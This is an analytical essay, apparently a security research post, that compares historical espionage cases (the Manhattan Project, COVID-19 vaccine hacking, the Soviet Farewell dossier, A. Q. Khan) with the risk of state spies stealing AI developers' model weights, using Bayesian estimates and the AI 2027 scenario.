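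The main break came from coded cables between Moscow and its offices abroad, which American Army codebreakers had begun working on in 1943 in a project later called Venona. The code was unbreakable if nobody used the same page of key numbers twice, but a Soviet agency had printed some pages in duplicate. The codebreakers slowly recovered parts of the text by comparing messages that shared a page. In December 1946 they read a 1944 message that listed scientists working on the bomb. The cables led investigators to Fuchs in 1949, four years after he had handed over the description of the plutonium bomb and around the time the Soviets tested their copy.

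Even then, exposure didn't always lead to a trial, so a count of convictions would have missed Hall, one of the two most important spies at the laboratory. By the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what he had done but lacked the evidence for a strong case. Harry Gold, the courier for Fuchs and Greenglass, had not worked with Hall, so his testimony was no use against him. Hall was never charged, and the government did not publish the decrypted cables until 1995.

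The evidence also came from outside Los Alamos. The laboratory could have searched its own staff for years without learning what Soviet officers had told Moscow. AI developers are in a similar position today, because the NSA might intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages about its sources, but a company almost certainly can't. If the US government shares such evidence with developers, they could learn of spies that their own monitoring missed.

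### What can silence tell us?

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that foreign spies have penetrated an AI developer, and that any penetration would have a 10% chance of becoming public by now. Nothing has become public. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the revised estimate:

*P(penetrated, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 47%*

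The 0.9 is the chance of silence if spies are inside, and the 1 is the chance if they aren't, assuming nobody publishes a false report. The silence lowers the estimate by only three percentage points because it was nearly as likely with spies inside as without them.

| Chance that a penetration becomes public | Estimate after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

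The chance that an attack becomes public is probably near the low end for the most capable attackers, since very few of the highly resourced state attacks known to RAND's experts had become public. The absence of publicity does become somewhat stronger evidence against a penetration over time. If a penetration has a 10% chance of becoming public each year, five years without publicity would lower the estimated probability of a penetration from 50% to 37%.

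Silence can't settle the argument between people who start from very different estimates. Harris and Harris think China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. If that means 95%, and a penetration would have had a 10% chance of becoming public, silence lowers the estimate to 94%. A sceptic who starts from 10% moves to 9%. They still disagree about as much as before, because they read the history, the incentives and the quality of the companies' security differently.

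### How does the record compare with AI 2027?

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, along with a separate security forecast. In the scenario, the leading American developer begins 2026 with protection at about SL2 and is working towards SL3. In mid-2026, as China's leaders commit to catching up, Chinese intelligence steps up its plans to steal the company's weights. In February 2027 China steals the weights of the company's best model.

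The scenario's forecast of the companies' protection has held up well. Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly rated at or just below SL3 in December 2026, which is close to what the scenario implies for that date.

The forecast of Chinese effort is much harder to assess. Alibaba's alleged campaign and the intrusions that Google described both took place at about the predicted time. But distillation by a company differs from a government ordering its spies to steal weights, and there is no public evidence of such an order. Anyone who expected attacks to grow steadily with the value of AI would also have predicted many attacks in 2026, even without a decision in Beijing.

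In the scenario, the developer's monitoring software detects the theft as it happens, and the company tells the White House. Nobody at Los Alamos detected the spying there as it happened, although a terabyte leaving a data centre is easier to detect than a physicist memorising secrets. Even a company that detected a theft might keep it secret, because either it or the government wanted to. If a theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, the lack of a reported theft in February 2027 would be very weak evidence against the forecast.

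## Did spying rise with value in cases without the wartime conditions?

Spying rose with value in three cases that lacked some of the conditions of the 1940s: COVID-19 vaccine research in 2020, Soviet collection of Western technology in the 1970s and 1980s, and A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs in the Netherlands. But in each case the attackers responded to what the technology was worth to them, which could differ greatly from what it was worth to its owner. A rival's needs are therefore a better guide to the espionage pressure on AI developers than the developers' valuations.

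### COVID-19 vaccines

Competing companies held much of the vaccine research, as they do with AI research. The attackers had no wartime alliance to give them cover, and there are no ideological volunteers in the public record. The research became far more valuable within a few months as the pandemic spread.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of two Chinese hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, alleges that on 25 January Li looked for weaknesses in the network of a Maryland biotech company that had announced vaccine research less than a week earlier. It alleges that on 1 February he did the same to a Californian company that had announced work on antiviral drugs the day before, and that he also examined the network of a Massachusetts vaccine company. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2020), Moderna, which is based in Massachusetts, confirmed that the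 FBI had told it about suspected reconnaissance. China denied the accusation, according to the same report.

This speed doesn't establish that Beijing had made vaccines a top priority by January. Looking for weaknesses takes little effort, and the hackers chose targets partly by reading business news, so a company's announcement could attract them without an order. They worked partly for profit and partly for China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors say they sometimes reacted quickly to what they thought the government wanted. For example, they targeted a pastor in Chengdu days after the provincial government banned his church.

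The hackers also kept up their other hacking. The indictment describes activity against about fifteen targets in 2020, only four of which were known for work on COVID-19. In March 2020 the pair allegedly took about 900 gigabytes of documents from a Spanish electronics and defence company. Prosecutors chose these examples from hundreds of victims, so the share of COVID-19 targets is only a rough guide to how the hackers spent their time.

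There is better evidence of a government's own effort in Russia's case. In the NCSC's *Advisory* (2020), published on 16 July, British and Canadian agencies judged that the hacking group APT29 was almost certainly part of Russian intelligence. They said it had targeted vaccine developers in Britain, Canada and the United States throughout 2020, very probably to steal research. America's NSA agreed. The group usually targets governments, diplomats and energy companies, among others, so Russian intelligence had assigned part of an existing team to vaccines, though the agencies didn't say how much of it.

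The NSA thought the Russians wanted to speed up their own vaccine rather than sabotage anyone else's, and officials suggested that the attacks had not been very successful, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*. Russia denied responsibility.

Microsoft's *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (2020) describes how, by November, another Russian group and two North Korean ones had also attacked seven companies in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Most of the seven were testing vaccines in clinical trials. Microsoft said its products had blocked most of the attacks. Its count is incomplete because it sees mainly its own customers, and it has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells those products.

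The attackers' known gains were small. The indictment of Li and Dong doesn't say whether they obtained any COVID-19 research, as The Washington Times (2020) noted. It does allege that they took 107 gigabytes from two American drug companies in early 2019. Drug companies were therefore already targets before the pandemic. The pandemic increased the pressure on those working on vaccines, but attackers probably shifted some of their effort from other targets, so total spying may have risen much less.

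Judging by the vaccine case, a public announcement by an AI developer can attract attackers within days, and several states will try at the same time. The case is a poor guide to how much effort they will commit. The pandemic gave every government the same urgent need at about the same time, whereas governments still disagree about how much AI matters. Governments could also expect to buy vaccines once companies were producing them, but China can't count on buying the best American models, so its reason to steal them may last longer.

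### How did the Soviet Union rank what it wanted?

The best evidence that intelligence services rank technologies by value comes from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who volunteered to work for French intelligence. He supplied 4,000 KGB documents in 1981 under the code name Farewell. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the American response, explains in *The Farewell Dossier* that the KGB set up a new unit in 1970 to collect Western science and technology because Soviet industry was falling behind.

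The Soviet Union and the United States were rivals in the 1970s, although relations had improved enough for them to trade and exchange delegations. The technology belonged to many Western companies. The system for choosing what to collect worked roughly as follows, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985):

1. Equipment designers in twelve industries asked for the Western documents or hardware they needed.
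2. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production, turned their requests into a list of requirements, each with a priority and a sum of money.
3. The commission divided the approved requirements among the KGB, the GRU, East European intelligence services and at least four other Soviet agencies.
4. A state committee for science processed what the collectors obtained and monitored how industry used it.
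5. The ministries evaluated the results, and the commission reported each year to the country's leaders on how many requirements it had met and how much money it had saved.

The CIA probably wrote this account, which the Pentagon published without naming its author. Robert Gates, then the agency's head of analysis, enclosed a copy with a letter saying the recipient might find "the graphics and style familiar" (Gates, in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

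In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requirements a year. The collectors met roughly a third of them, and the rest stayed on the list. Weiss says that the KGB's technology officers had met two thirds to three quarters of their requirements. Both figures could be right if his covers several years. If an unmet requirement has a one in three chance of being met each year, its chance of being met within three years is 1 − (2/3)^3, or about 70%. Weiss's figure also covers only the KGB, while the one-third figure covers all the agencies.

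The priorities followed Soviet needs closely. The commission marked a request for a cruise missile's computer memory as most critical, apparently because Soviet engineers were developing long-range cruise missiles and had trouble making reliable computers for them. It allowed over 200,000 roubles, about $560,000 at the time, for selected research documents on American missile defence, and over 50,000 roubles for documents on the space shuttle's control system.

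Most requirements didn't justify enormous spending. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year, or $1.4 billion. That is an average of $400,000 for each of the 3,500 requirements, far less than the $1 billion that the draft SL5 standard assumes for a single top-priority operation. The comparison is rough, because the fund paid for documents and hardware and probably not for the KGB's officers. But it fits RAND's view that even the most capable states mount such operations infrequently.

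What the Soviets stole also depended on what they could get legally. If open or legal means failed, the state committee for science asked Soviet intelligence to get the technology secretly, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). In 1974 President Nixon banned the export of the most powerful computers to communist countries. Weiss, who led the study behind that decision, writes that the Soviets then had to build such machines themselves, with help from espionage. A technology can therefore become a bigger target without becoming more valuable, because its owner stops selling it.

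The thefts helped the Soviet armed forces a good deal. More than 5,000 military research projects a year benefited in the early 1980s, up from over 4,000 in the late 1970s. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, said that Western technology had eliminated or greatly shortened stages of research in 27% of these projects and raised technical standards in 66%, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). But the Soviets acquired 100,000 documents each year and used only about a fifth of them in military research.

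But the Soviet Union did not catch up in computing. Weiss puts it more than ten years behind in computers and microelectronics in the early 1970s. He also cites a later estimate of 15 years by Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviets copied IBM's 370 computer while American companies were designing its successors. A country that copies finished products has to keep stealing new ones, and so would a thief of model weights.

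The American government took eleven years to get good evidence of the programme. Weiss and a few colleagues suspected it in the early 1970s, partly because Soviet delegations behaved oddly. On a visit to Boeing, one guest put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Intelligence officials told them there was no evidence of a grand plan, but the officials had not asked anyone to collect any. After Vetrov's documents arrived, Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources.

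Weiss took part in these events and had an interest in showing he had been right. The Pentagon published its figures while it was arguing for tighter export controls, and Soviet officials had reasons to report large savings to their superiors. The requirements are harder to dismiss, because Soviet officials drew them up for their own use and probably did not expect Americans to read them.

If the pattern in the Soviet lists holds for AI, a state will rank developers' secrets by how well they fill gaps in its own programme. China might therefore rank a method for training with fewer chips above the weights of a model it expects to match in three months. Stricter limits on chips and on access to models would also increase spying.

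The prediction is weaker for China than it was for the Soviet Union. A single Soviet commission could collect requests from the whole arms industry, but Chinese AI companies compete with one another, and some can copy American models without their government's help. No comparable Chinese list has become public. The nearest substitute is Made in China 2025, a published plan for developing ten areas of advanced manufacturing. According to *Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers Remarks for Press Conference*, the intrusions by Li and Dong covered eight of them. But categories such as "new materials" and "next generation information technology" are so broad that two active hackers could cover most of them without following any plan, and the pair also stole from several makers of computer games.

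### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

A uranium centrifuge spins a gas very fast so that the heavier atoms move outwards, leaving more of the rare uranium-235 near the centre. Repeating this many times can produce fuel for a power station, and continuing for longer can produce material for a bomb. In the early 1970s Urenco, a consortium formed by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, was developing centrifuges to make reactor fuel for sale.

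Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had studied in Europe and had a Dutch-speaking wife. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering company that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. The authorities had cleared him only for less sensitive work. But the company needed someone who understood both metallurgy and German, and he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo soon after he started. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there helping translate German designs for an advanced centrifuge.

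The value of a bomb to Pakistan had risen sharply by then. Pakistan lost a war with India, its larger neighbour, in 1971, and its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, began a bomb programme in January 1972. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. A few months later Khan wrote to Bhutto to offer his help, and the two met that December. Like Theodore Hall, Khan volunteered, but he acted out of loyalty to his own country.

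Bhutto's government was already trying to get plutonium, so it had made the bomb a higher priority before the theft. But Pakistan had not placed Khan in Amsterdam. He had taken the job there two years before India's test, and it gave him access that Pakistan could not easily have arranged quickly. Fuchs, too, was working on the secret before the Soviet Union had much use for it.

Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copies of designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. Knowing the suppliers was nearly as useful as having the designs, because Pakistan could buy many of the parts from European companies. Khan later claimed that his laboratory had first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after his return. He had good reason to exaggerate his role, and hundreds of other engineers worked on the project. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998, although it could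 probably have built one in the 1980s.

Dutch security failed even though people noticed what Khan was doing. Frits Veerman, a technician who shared an office with him, became suspicious and warned the company. In October 1975, after Pakistani officials tried to buy centrifuge parts in Europe, FDO moved Khan to other work, but nobody arrested him. Ruud Lubbers, who was the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him. If that is true, the Americans misjudged how much damage he could do.

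A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but only for letters he wrote after he left, asking former colleagues for secret information. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

AI developers may face three problems that arose in Khan's case. First, a company may protect a secret according to its commercial value even though the secret is worth far more to a foreign state. Urenco used its centrifuge technology to produce reactor fuel, and Pakistan wanted the same technology to build a bomb. Second, an employee may gain access to secrets he isn't cleared to see because colleagues need his help, as Khan did when he translated the German designs. Third, a thief may pass a secret on to others. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and a file of model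 weights would be much easier to pass on.

The comparison with Khan is less useful for predicting how soon a thief could use what he stole or how a company would detect the theft. Pakistan still had to buy parts and build a plant, and those purchases warned Western governments after the theft. Stolen weights need only chips, and a thief who already owns them may give no such warning. But the copying itself may be easier to detect, because an AI developer can record who opens each file on its network, whereas Khan could copy papers by hand.

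### How do the cases compare?

| | Manhattan Project | COVID-19 vaccines | Farewell | Khan | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the states | Wartime allies | Mostly rivals that traded | Rivals that traded | Friendly | Rivals, and partners that trade freely |
| Type of holder | One state programme | Competing companies and research bodies | Many companies and universities | Contractor to a state-backed consortium | Competing companies |
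| Insider motive | Mostly communism | No known insider | Varied; many collectors were officials | Nationalism and probably ambition | Money, national loyalty or pressure; little evidence so far |
| Form of the secret | Designs and engineering data | Research data and production methods | Documents and equipment | Designs and lists of suppliers | Weights, code and know-how |
| Speed of the rise | Two years for the KGB, four for Stalin | Days for some hackers, months for others | About a decade | Months after India's test | Hours for one distiller; unknown for intelligence services |
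| Speed of detection | Four years or more for Fuchs | About six months until public warnings | Eleven years | About a year for suspicion; too late to stop him | Days for a hidden recorder; unknown for capable spies |

Spying doesn't seem to need a wartime alliance to rise with value. The vaccine hackers worked from their own countries and targeted rival states, while Khan's employer had little reason to see Pakistan as an enemy. Ideology also seems unnecessary, although the only person in the three later cases who rivals Fuchs in importance was a volunteer with a strong political motive. The vaccine hackers had no known insider, and their known gains were the smallest.

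How quickly attackers can pursue a new target depends mostly on the resources they already have. Russia's hackers could turn to vaccine companies within months because they had staff and tools from earlier work, and Li could examine a new company the day after reading about it. The intelligence services that might attack AI developers already have hackers, so they are unlikely to react as slowly as Moscow did in the 1940s unless their leaders doubt that AI matters.

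Detection of the cases in the table depended on what investigators were looking for. Western agencies were watching for attacks on vaccine research in 2020 and reported them within months. But Li and Dong had been hacking since at least 2009, and private security companies were not tracking them as an organised threat. Investigators first discovered their work on computers at Hanford, the site that had made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working With the Ministry of State Security Charged*. The pair had broken into Hanford in 2015, five years before they were indicted.

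### Famous thefts are a biased sample

Cases like these exaggerate how closely spying follows value, because people write about the theft of things that turned out to matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new technologies become very valuable, and spies target 200 of the 1,000 at random. On average, they will target 20 of the valuable ones and 180 of the others. If historians write only about those 20, every famous case will involve a valuable secret and determined spies, even though the spies ignored value when they chose their targets.

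Testing the link between value and spying also requires data on the 80 valuable technologies that nobody attacked and the 180 less valuable ones that spies did attack. In this example, spies attacked 20% of both groups, so value made no difference. The real rates probably differ, since Soviet officials ranked the requests on their lists by usefulness, but nobody can work out the true difference from a handful of well-known thefts.

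Germany and Japan apparently never spied on the Manhattan Project, though they had at least as much reason as the Soviet Union to want the bomb's secrets. People tend to leave this out, and a writer who considers only Soviet spying will conclude that the bomb's value made spying inevitable.

The best-known cases also tend to be thefts that succeeded and were later discovered. Leaving out failures makes spies look more effective than they are, while leaving out undiscovered thefts makes them look less effective. The most careful spies are the least likely to appear in any history, so the known cases may also make detection look easier than it is. Without Vetrov, the Soviet programme might have remained a suspicion among a few officials in Washington.

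The Soviet requirements are least affected by this bias because they include items the collectors failed to obtain. Officials wrote down each requirement before anyone knew whether it would be met, and about two thirds were still unmet at the end of each year. Most concerned equipment and documents that no historian would otherwise have mentioned. The record still omits valuable technologies that no Soviet designer thought to request, so it is better evidence of how a service ranks what it knows it wants than of how soon it recognises something new.
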